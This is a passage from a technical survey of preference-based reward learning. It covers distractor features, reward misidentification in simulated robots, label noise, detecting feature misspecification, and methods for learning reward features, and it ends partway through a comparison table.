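A distractor that varies independently of everything the person cares about mainly increases the number of answers needed. When there are few answers, some distractors will correlate with them by chance. Among 100 independent distractors, the strongest correlation with the answers will typically be nearly 0.4 for 50 answers and about 0.04 for 5,000.

In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of irrelevant features by adding random numbers to the states of simulated robots. For Cheetah, a running robot, this increased the number of inputs from 17 to 171. Their method, R2N, starts with only 20% of the possible connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward network. During training, it repeatedly drops the weakest fifth of these connections and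 adds the same number of new ones where the gradient of the error is largest. It does the same in the agent's networks. Over time, more of the connections led to the real features.

R2N improved the final performance of three existing algorithms on all five tasks, by 50% or more in almost half of the 15 combinations. A program with access to the true reward supplied the preference labels. The improvement depended on sparse connections in both the reward network and the agent's networks, so distractors do some of their damage after the reward has been learned.

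The researchers then made the distractors harder to recognise by drawing their values from the same distributions as the real features. Performance fell, although R2N still did better than the algorithm without it. These distractors still had no lasting link with the preferences, because their values didn't follow the real features from moment to moment. A distractor that follows a relevant feature is a more serious problem, because more clips of the same kind won't show which of the two matters.

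### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it.

The three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get trajectories of varying quality, the team took an agent trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair of trajectories using the true reward, without errors. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and its inputs included everything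 needed to calculate the true reward. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for a million steps.

The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the learned reward for an agent trained on the learned reward and for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first agent | Learned reward of the second agent |
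|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the failures came from the learned reward, not from poor training of the agents. The failing agents found behaviour with a much *higher* learned reward than that of the successful agents.

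In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward was correctly lower for a folded arm than for one that reached the target, but it was highest for a folded arm spinning. In the training trajectories, joint speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this weight is 0.05 and that speeds during training stay between −2 and 2. Joint speed then changes the reward by at most 0.1 per step, which rarely affects a comparison. An arm spinning at speed 100 gains 5 per step, which can easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

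In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from in front. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front and positive behind. The part of the true reward that concerns distance behaves like −|d|, while the learned reward behaved more like d:

| Spoon position | d | −\|d\| | d |
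|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the mouth | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The two formulas agree wherever there were many training examples. Hand-written features have an advantage here, because a designer who writes a feature for the distance to the mouth has already ruled out this mistake.

The scratching robot made a similar mistake with the direction of its target. It also learned to reward moving two of its joints, so it turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

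The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 trajectories, so the data is less varied than it may appear. More data still helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with all 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success rose only from 0% to 1%. In Reacher, it rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13 to −43.

The learned reward also failed badly in Lunar Lander. Its accuracy was 94%, but the agent trained on it got a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for an agent trained on the true reward. Only one of the learned reward's nine inputs was a distractor, so removing irrelevant features isn't a complete solution.

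Cheetah was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was correctly higher for the expert agent than for the new one, so the new agent's poor performance came from its training. Misidentification is not inevitable, and it may be less likely when a single feature determines most of the reward.

### What made the learned rewards worse

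Tien and colleagues varied one factor at a time. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 inputs, including the joint angles and speeds, have no direct effect on the true reward. Removing all eight of these distractors greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and each one left in made it worse. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main mistake involved a relevant feature, the direction of the mouth.

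Errors in the answers also made behaviour much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. The team used four kinds of imperfect simulated people based on B-Pref, and for two of them accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers. In one set of runs, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong, yet increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 made behaviour worse. Combining errors with distractors was especially harmful.

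A comparison in Feeding helps explain why the accuracy was misleading. On the training trajectories, the reward learned from imperfect answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers (EPIC distances of 0.136 and 0.165). On the trajectories the trained agents produced, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Testing on held-out pairs from the original trajectories measures closeness only on that first set.

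The team then tested a missing feature by hiding the food particles from the learner, but the simulated person still judged whether the food reached the patient's mouth.

| What the agent learned from in Feeding | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, food visible | 0.973 |
| Learned reward, food hidden | 0.040 |
| True reward, food hidden from the agent | 0.990 |

The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The last row shows that a robot can feed someone without observing the food particles, so the missing information mattered because the *reward* lacked it. The success rate with visible food is higher than in the main experiment, probably because the reward network was larger, which helped on this task.

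In Itch Scratching, the robot failed even with the right inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The researchers tried more data, a larger network, perfect answers and removing the distractors, but the robot still failed. Adding a feature called "scratched", which records whether all three conditions hold, greatly improved performance.

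This matters even more for a linear reward. If touching, moving and pressing gently are three yes-or-no features with positive weights, a robot earns part of the reward for pressing gently even when it is touching nothing. No choice of weights can reward only the combination of all three. A designer should therefore write features for the events people care about as well as for the components of those events.

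Two attempted repairs failed. The team first penalised the agent for behaving differently from the training trajectories, but the agent exploited the combined reward and did even worse. They then sampled ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the older ones, and retrained. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the agent still behaved poorly. The second result is surprising because new comparisons should correct the reward where it is wrong. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and still consider better data collection promising.

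### Later tests and repairs

More recent work confirms the basic problem. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks, Pick and Pull, and always blue in the other two, Push and Place. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the correct trajectory. These are the results when the learner received images:

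| Training | Pick, same colours | Pick, swapped | Pull, same colours | Pull, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 83% | 17% | 100% | 5% |
| Four tasks together | 87% | 53% | 100% | 59% |
| Four tasks together, with reasons | 98% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% means that the learned reward depends almost entirely on colour, since a reward that depended on neither size nor colour would have an accuracy of about 50%.

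For the last row, each answer came with a reason, "the cube is larger". The method, called ReCouPLe, represents both the trajectory and the reason as vectors. It splits the trajectory vector φ into a part that points along the reason vector u and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ = (φ·u / ‖u‖²)u + remainder

Suppose two trajectories differ by 0.6 along the direction for "larger" and by 0.8 at right angles to it, perhaps because of colour. Ordinary training can use either difference to explain the person's choice. This method has to use the difference along "larger", because training pushes the part at right angles to contribute the same amount to the reward of both trajectories.

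In a version with numerical inputs instead of images, dropping the requirement on the remainder reduced the average accuracy after the swap from 87% to 73%. Not every answer needs a reason. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on Pick after the swap was 78%, compared with 54% for ordinary training on that task alone.

The middle row of the table shows a large improvement without using any reasons. Training on all four tasks meant that red was sometimes the right colour and sometimes the wrong one. An experimenter who can vary the clips in this way may need to ask for fewer reasons, or none.

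In the experiment, a perfect correlation didn't always mislead the learner. With numerical inputs, accuracy on Push stayed at 99% after the swap, even after ordinary training on that task alone. The reasons came from a program and were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be less reliable, and they haven't tested the method on real robots.

The effect of errors depends on which pairs of trajectories they occur in. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated people who erred on particular kinds of pairs, such as very similar trajectories, trajectories that differ in how hard the motors work, or pairs the current reward model was unsure about. They then trained agents with RIME, which tries to identify wrong answers by how strongly they differ from the model's predictions.

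At an error rate of 10%, these errors were harder to handle than purely random ones in 83% of cases across three simulated robots. On the running Cheetah, RIME was compared with three algorithms that don't try to remove wrong answers, and it was not the best in 94% of cases. The figure was 63% for a two-legged walker and 56% for a four-legged one.

One exception was the walker with 30% of answers wrong, where the average true reward was 625 when errors were linked to motor effort and 363 when they were random. Errors on similar trajectories can also be fairly harmless. A small vision-language model got 46% of its comparisons wrong on a pole-balancing task, mostly on images that looked alike, yet training on its answers worked far better than training with the same rate of random errors. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of individual error types is uncertain, but the error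 rate alone is clearly a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do.

Language models have similar problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how reward models for chatbots can learn to reward the length or style of a response, and argues that a robust reward shouldn't depend on such qualities. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives an example from an odd-one-out task. In training, four of the five foods always came from one category, such as fruit. A reward model could therefore succeed by learning to pick the food that wasn't a fruit, rather than the one that differed from the others. On other categories, it often did no better than guessing. The paper's method, DIAL, also trained on unlabelled examples from the new categories and learned the right rule.

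### Detecting that the features can't explain a person

A learner that compares different weights will always find some that fit best, even if none fits well. In two papers by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot estimates both the weights and how well its features explain the person's behavior.

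They do this by learning the reliability coefficient β along with the weights. For comparisons, β would multiply w·ψ in the logistic formula, with w fixed at length 1 so that β alone measures reliability. The learner keeps a probability for every combination of w and β. If some direction of w explains the answers well, the posterior probability is highest for that direction with a high β. If the most probable β is low for every direction, the features probably can't explain what the person is doing.

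Bobu's team tested this on demonstrations and physical corrections instead of comparisons. In the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup over a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β with the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights.

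The 2018 paper uses a quicker estimate for corrections, so the robot can respond while it is moving. When a person pushes the arm with force u, the robot calculates u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, 7 for a seven-jointed arm. If ‖u‖² is 10 and ‖u\*‖² is 9, the person pushed efficiently and β̂ is 3.5. If ‖u\*‖² is only 3, most of the effort did nothing for the known features and β̂ is 0.5. Suppose someone pushes the arm sideways, away from their body, and it also dips slightly towards the table. An ordinary learner would infer that the person wants the cup lower. With a low β̂, the robot mostly ignores the correction.

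In a study with 12 people, this method significantly reduced the robot's errors when its features didn't include what people were correcting, but made no significant difference when they did. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour. They didn't rate the robot as any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

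The method can fail when features are correlated. When Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position, some of the people who were avoiding their own bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. The same would happen in the clearance example, where a weight of −0.6 explains every preference perfectly. A low β can reveal a missing feature that varies independently of the others, but not one that a known feature can stand in for.

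A low β can also come from ordinary mistakes or a badly written feature. One of the robot's known features added up the distance to the table at every point of the movement, so the ideal demonstration was to lower the cup at once and slide it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot treated them as unreliable. The robot recovered the right weights only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

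The repeated questions described earlier can help distinguish a missing feature from noise. Suppose smoothness varies independently of clearance, both have normal distributions with the same spread, and the passenger never makes a mistake. A learner with only the clearance feature would predict about 65% of the answers correctly. It would be equally accurate for a passenger who cared only about clearance but answered 35% of the questions wrongly at random. But when the questions are repeated, the first passenger gives the same answer every time, while the second does so only about 55% of the time.

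Repeated answers also show how accurate the predictions could be. If someone gives the same answer to 90% of repeated questions, and mistakes are random and equally likely on every question, the best possible accuracy is about 95%. A model that reaches only 65% is missing something, which may be a feature, a nonlinear effect, or a judgement about what happens after the clip ends. A person who remembers their earlier answers will seem too consistent, so it helps to leave a gap before repeating a question and to swap the positions of the two clips. Someone who misreads a clip in the same way each time will also look consistent.

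Experimenters should run this test before filtering out "wrong" answers. If the learner has only the clearance feature, the answers in which smoothness outweighed clearance will look most suspicious. A filter like RIME's may discard or reverse them, which would remove the best evidence that a feature is missing.

### Checks for an experimenter

It helps to compute the correlation between every pair of feature differences in the candidate queries before collecting answers. Features that might matter but aren't in the reward, such as smoothness, are worth including because they are easy to compute from recorded trajectories. If two features have a correlation near 1 or −1, the queries need clips that separate them. In the clearance example, these could be clips with the same clearance but different smoothness, and clips of cars that keep their distance without swerving.

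After fitting the weights, the designer can check whether any have an implausible sign, and refit them on clips from different sources to see whether they change. The designer can then check whether any unused feature helps predict the answers the model got wrong. If there are no candidates left, the designer can try a flexible learned feature instead. Adding one improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers in the study by Katz and colleagues. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best.

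If two features still can't be separated, researchers can test the reward on held-out pairs in which the features' usual relationship is reversed, as in the colour swap. Accuracy well below 50% on these pairs shows that the reward depends on the wrong feature. The robot can also ask a person directly about features they have taught poorly.

The most important check is to optimise the learned reward and watch what happens. Do this in several environments, including some that differ from those in the queries. Then compare the optimised trajectory with one that is known to be good, such as a careful demonstration from the same starting point:

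| Higher learned reward | Person prefers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised trajectory | Optimised trajectory | No fault in this environment |
| Optimised trajectory | Good trajectory | The learned reward is wrong |
| Good trajectory | Either | The planner or training failed to find the best behaviour |

A wrong reward can be diagnosed by multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature between the two trajectories. The largest products show where the optimised trajectory gained its advantage. For the spinning arm, joint speed would be among the largest. For a neural network, Tien and colleagues used the gradient of the reward with respect to each input and the range of that input over the trajectory. The range matters because a small gradient can have a large effect when the input takes extreme values.

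They also trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the training trajectories, and used it to estimate how different the two were. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 with the food visible and 45.7 with it hidden. A large difference is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, since a good agent may do things that no clip showed. A small difference doesn't prove that the reward is right either. Removing the distractors in Feeding *raised* the estimate from 4.7 to 7.0.

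A simpler check for hand-written features is to plot the range of each feature in the query clips and mark the values from the optimised trajectory. If a value falls far outside the range, the designer can ask people to compare that trajectory with more ordinary ones, then refit the weights. If the behaviour is still bad after a few rounds, changing the features is probably better than asking more questions.

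## Learning features instead of writing them

If the hand-written features can't explain someone's answers, the designer can write another or have an algorithm learn one. The formula w·φ works the same way wherever φ comes from. Merker and colleagues allow for features that a designer writes, a network learns or a language model proposes. But the source affects how much data the learner needs and how much of the result a person can read. The methods below are ordered roughly from the most hand-writing to the least.

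### One learned feature beside the written ones

Katz and colleagues kept the four Driver features and added a fifth, which a small neural network computes at every moment:

r = w₁φ₁ + … + w₄φ₄ + w₅ · network(x, d, θ, v)

The inputs are the car's sideways position x, its distance d from the other car, its heading θ and its speed v. They pass through one layer of 100 units to a single output. A hyperbolic tangent keeps that output between −1 and 1, so it is comparable in size to the written features. The team also tried adding several learned features, but these were redundant.

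Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, which the program chose using the written features alone. The first 70 answers trained the network, and the other 30 were used to choose between trained networks. Each driver then answered the same 75 test queries. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the person's answers, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss. The formula printed in the paper has its signs wrong. Minimising it would lower the probability of trajectory A whichever trajectory the person chose, so anyone repeating the study should use a standard cross-entropy function.

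The network has about 600 adjustable numbers and only 70 answers to fit, so what it learns depends on its random starting point. Katz's team trained it 40 times for each person and kept the five networks with the best validation accuracy.

Test accuracy rose by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The gains tended to be small for people whose answers the written features already predicted well. The extra feature had little left to explain for the driver who gained nothing, but adding it still did harm. When the team picked the best of 10,000 trajectories under each learned reward, only this driver's was unsafe. Dropping the network whenever it doesn't improve validation accuracy would be sensible, but 30 queries are too few to detect a small gain, because the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 7 percentage points.

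Nearly everyone's best trajectory was the same with the written features alone, as in the earlier driving studies, but the trajectories varied with the fifth feature. Some of that variation may be noise, since networks this flexible would differ from person to person even if everyone had the same preferences. Testing each driver's network on the other drivers' answers would show how much of the variation reflects real differences between drivers.

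A network has no readable formula, so the team plotted its output while changing one or two inputs at a time. For one driver, the output was highest just to the left of the other car, which they interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. That interpretation goes beyond what the network can represent, because its inputs include the distance to the other car but not which side it is on. The network can express "left of the other car" only as a position on the road. The other car followed the same path in every clip, so the clips couldn't distinguish a preference for a place on the road from a preference for being to the left of that car. If the other car were in the left lane, the preferred position wouldn't move with it.

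The weights on the written features also become harder to interpret. For some drivers, the network gave higher reward to right turns and the weight on the written heading feature cancelled this out, so neither the network's output nor that weight is very informative on its own.

The designer still chooses the inputs. The first network's inputs didn't show whether the other car was ahead or behind. A network with a fifth input, the lengthwise gap divided by the difference in speed, learned that the same driver preferred to be in front, although adding this input didn't have that effect for everyone. None of the inputs describes how the steering changes from one moment to the next, so neither network could learn that a passenger dislikes jerky steering.

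### Replacing the weighted sum

A Gaussian process keeps the written features and drops the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, the reward is f(φ(ξ)), where f can be any smooth function. Before any answers, the method assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Apart from a small correction, the assumed correlation between the rewards of two trajectories is

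exp(−θ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²)

With θ = 1, the rewards of two trajectories have a correlation of 0.78 if their features are 0.5 apart and 0.02 if they are 2 apart. So if a person prefers trajectory A, the estimated reward rises for trajectories close to A and hardly changes for distant ones. The correction fixes the reward at zero for one reference point, because adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change the comparisons. The method can still choose queries by information gain.

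Ten people taught a real Fetch robot a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, which each person had scored from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. A reward linear in these two features is always highest at an extreme, such as the hardest shot to the far left, so it cannot favour a target in the middle.

| Reward model, 15 queries each | Accuracy on test queries | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
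|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative queries | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, informative queries | 0.62 | 3.4 |

Each person answered only five test queries, so the accuracies amount to about 37 and 31 correct answers out of 50. The ratings are stronger evidence. But the task guaranteed that the weighted sum would do badly, and the study doesn't show how often real preferences have this shape.

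The Gaussian process's extra freedom means it needs more answers as the number of features grows. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) gave the learner ten features for Swimmer, which were averages of the robot's states and actions. When the simulated person's reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the weighted sum after 200 queries. It caught up on Driver, which had four features, and on Tosser, which had two. Choosing each query took about 83 seconds. A faster version took 0.12 seconds by always including the trajectory that currently looks best, but it is better suited to finding one good trajectory than to learning the whole reward.

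The choice of units matters more here than in a linear reward, where a weight can correct a feature's scale. The formula has a single θ for all features, so measuring one of them in centimetres instead of metres makes it dominate the distance between trajectories.

Under this formula, the estimated reward also approaches zero far from the data, because all the correlations do. The spinning arm in the previous section gained reward without limit as its speed rose, which couldn't happen with this model. But if every familiar trajectory has a negative reward, an unfamiliar one will look better simply because it is unfamiliar, though neither paper tests this.

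A person can inspect the whole reward as a map when there are two features, but with ten they can look only at slices of it, as with the neural network.

### Rewards built as decision trees

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, aimed for a reward that people can read in full. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the current state and action, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. Each route through the tests ends in a leaf with its own reward. A trajectory's features are the numbers of steps it spends in each leaf, so the total is still a weighted sum. The designer chooses the quantities available for the tests, and the algorithm finds the thresholds:

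1. Estimate one overall score for each trajectory from all the comparisons.
2. Divide each score evenly over the trajectory's steps.
3. Give each leaf the average score of the steps that fall in it.
4. Split whichever leaf most reduces the remaining error, and repeat up to a maximum size.
5. Merge leaves again, and keep the size that best predicts the answers after a small penalty for each leaf.

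Step 2 is the weak point because it rewards a leaf when good trajectories pass through it, whether or not the person cares about being there. Suppose one 200-step trajectory has a score of 100 and another has −100, so each step counts as 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. A leaf with 150 steps from the first and 50 from the second gets a reward of 0.25.

Each experiment used 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time. With simulated answers, the trained agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward in two of four tasks, and slightly worse in the other two. With answers from 62 people, the method worked for Lunar Lander and for balancing a pendulum, but failed in a maze and in a task where a car drives to a goal. This is the tree for the car:

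| Where the car is | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Within 1.16 of the goal | 0.61 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.05 |
| Further away, more than about 1.7 to either side of its starting line | −0.57 or −0.46 |
| Further away, near the starting line, facing away from the goal | 0.25 or 0.15 |
| Further away, near the starting line, facing any other way | −0.41 or −0.05 |

The fourth row is clearly wrong. In one late run, the car reached the goal and earned about 63. In another, it drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it and earned about 51. The cause was a coincidence in the clips. The car always started facing right, and goals on that side were easier to reach, so in most successful trajectories the car drove straight ahead.

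The tree made this mistake visible, though it didn't prevent it. The same mistake would not have been visible in a neural network. Bewley and Lecue found the mistake themselves and didn't test whether other people could find such mistakes by reading a tree.

They also collected comparisons from one person while an agent was training. In the first Lunar Lander run, they fixed the reward after 100 flights. It rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the craft learned to crash. In a second run, they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, so the person could respond to this behaviour. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the agent almost matched one trained on the true reward.

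### Teaching one feature at a time

A comparison reflects everything the person cares about at once. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) propose teaching the features first and the reward afterwards. Their method, FERL, uses feature traces, which are sequences of states along which one feature steadily decreases. To teach a robot arm about being above a laptop, the person places the gripper over the middle of the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

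A neural network learns the feature from pairs of states within each trace. It is trained to give the earlier state in each pair the higher value, using the same logistic formula as for preferences. A trace of 20 states gives 190 pairs, which is far more training data than one comparison of trajectories provides, although the pairs overlap heavily.

The training also pushes all starting states towards one shared value and all end states towards another. Suppose one trace starts 5 cm above the laptop and another starts 50 cm above it. Because both starts should have the same value, the network learns that height doesn't matter. If every trace started at the same height, the network couldn't learn this from them. The method works best when the traces start at different heights and lead away in all directions.

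The robot can ask for traces when the reliability estimate from the previous section shows that its existing features explain a correction badly. It then learns a weight for the new feature from demonstrations or corrections. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) extends the idea to preferences. People first calibrate the features separately, then answer comparisons to teach a reward over them.

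When experts taught the features, the rewards usually generalised better than those from a network trained directly on demonstrations. In a user study, inexperienced users could also teach useful features, but their traces were noisier and the advantage was less clear. The pandemic forced the team to run that study online with a simulated arm, which probably made the traces worse.

Some features are awkward to teach this way. It is easy to demonstrate moving away from an object, but harder to give informative traces for slowing down near one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the original paper on FERL, adds that people may find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features, such as strict limits, which would take one line of code to write by hand.

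### Moving the objects instead of the robot

A trace can contain coincidences too. Pulling the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge and change its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion, so the laptop's position is the only possible explanation for the correction. In extended reality, the person can also change an object's properties, for example by filling an empty cup.

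The FERRET method has two main versions. The relational version receives hand-written quantities for each object, including its distance from the gripper, its type and whether it is open, fragile or hot. The graph version receives the objects' positions and properties and has to infer the relations itself.

Ngui and colleagues tested the methods in a scene where a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. No method could identify the laptop as the cause from traces that moved the robot, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the relational version learned nearly the right feature. The graph version marked too wide an area, and FERL failed because its inputs contained too little information about the scene.

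The experiment directly tests whether a feature-learning method can separate two things that usually occur together. The outcome depended on the kind of data, and the version with more written by hand made the best use of that data. The graph version did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and measured how closely the learned feature matched the true one. They haven't yet studied how ordinary people edit a scene, or used the edits to learn how much each feature should count.

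### Features from unlabelled trajectories

An algorithm can also find features without any human input. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 movements in which a robot arm hands somebody an object. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Each movement consisted of 50 positions of six joints, or 300 numbers, which the network compressed to four. The researchers also used this method to compress 1,500 gestures by Blossom, a small tabletop robot, from 200 numbers each to six. The compressed numbers are the features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

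This saves the designer from writing formulas, but the features capture whatever helps to reconstruct the joint positions, which may not be what people care about. A small turn of the wrist could determine whether a cup spills but contribute little to the reconstruction. The training data also limits what the features can capture. The team stretched or compressed every handover to nine seconds, so no weights could represent a preference for a quicker one. The joint positions don't include the location of the person or the object.

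The learned features have no names, so a person who reads that the third weight is 0.6 learns nothing from it. The best they can do is watch how the movement changes as one feature varies.

Dennler's team were mainly interested in how to choose the trajectories people see. Information gain tends to select trajectories that are equally good under the current estimate. As the estimate improves, the selected trajectories become mediocre, so people see no sign that the robot is learning. CMA-ES, a standard search method, samples around the best trajectories so far, but its samples often look alike. The team's algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, draws many such samples, groups them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster.

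In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 14 people taught both robots by ranking sets of three movements. The first two ratings run from 0 to 8. In the last column, a first place is worth 2 points and a last place 0.

| How the program chose movements | Robot seemed to adapt | Ease of use | Average ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
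| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG, but all three methods used the same learned features. The study therefore can't show whether those features captured people's preferences better or worse than hand-written ones would have.

A high alignment score in these simulations is not evidence that the features mean anything to people, because the simulated people's rewards were linear in the same features the learner used. For Lunar Lander, the four features came from an untrained neural network with random weights, yet CMA-ES-IG reached an average alignment score of 0.92. It reached 0.95 on a task with hand-written features for a robot's face.

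The number of learned features still matters. In an artificial test, the average alignment score across 30 rankings fell from 0.88 with four features to 0.52 with 32. Information gain fell further, from 0.93 to 0.37.

### Features from a language model

Language models can propose features that already have names. The simplest approach is to describe the task and ask for a list, but the list tends to be too long. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, add one feature at a time. Their system, ALGAE, learns from demonstrations:

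1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations.
2. Find the best trajectory under that reward.
3. Show GPT-4o this trajectory, a demonstration and the list of known features, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
4. Ask for code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat until the best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

For example, if the robot carries coffee over a laptop but the demonstration goes around it, the model might propose horizontal distance to the laptop as a feature. The table gives results for a simulated arm after the researchers moved the relevant object. The best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Each column heading names the missing feature.

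| Method | Laptop | Table height | Cup orientation | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists all features from the task description | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Model also sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Learning from the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did far better than the other methods for the laptop. The other differences were small for an experiment with three runs, and for the person ALGAE only tied with the simpler method. Learning from the raw state was hardly better than picking a trajectory at random. On a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, ALGAE's lead over the language model's own rewards grew, because those rewards included the robot's position relative to every object in sight.

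The system had some help in step 5, where it judged closeness using the true features. Nobody would know these in practice, so a person would have to watch the robot and say whether it was right. The prompt for the arm also hints at the answer by mentioning a fragile cup at risk of slipping and suggesting the robot's position and orientation as things to consider. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants. The model is likely to identify the laptop as relevant, but less likely to identify someone's dislike of having a robot behind them.

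A language model can choose the right quantities to reward and still write the wrong formulas for them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and body height, but its formulas lowered the reward for speeds above 1 m/s and body heights above 1.2 m, although the task allows both. It also rewarded posture separately from movement, which made standing still attractive early in training. Preference learning could change the weights of these terms but, as with the Driver speed formula, not the target values inside them.

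Removing features from a list is easier than inventing them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a language model receives the names of eight features and picks those a typical person would consider necessary. It should leave out the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead trains one reward model that takes the person's instruction as an input, so the same model can serve people with different preferences.

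Most of this work starts from demonstrations. A designer who has comparisons instead could try the same loop on pairs of clips that the current reward ranks wrongly, asking the language model what the preferred clips have in common.

### Missing features and coincidences

Learned features can pick up something the designer forgot, but they can also pick up a coincidence in the clips. We can't tell which happened from a gain in accuracy on similar clips. The table shows what researchers have measured for each method.

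| Method | Capturing what the designer left out | Resisting coincidences | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural feature | Better predictions for 14 of 15 drivers | Not measured | Plots of one or two inputs |
| Gaussian process | Better predictions and ratings from 10 people, but for a missing curve, not a missing feature | Not measured | The whole reward, if there are two features |
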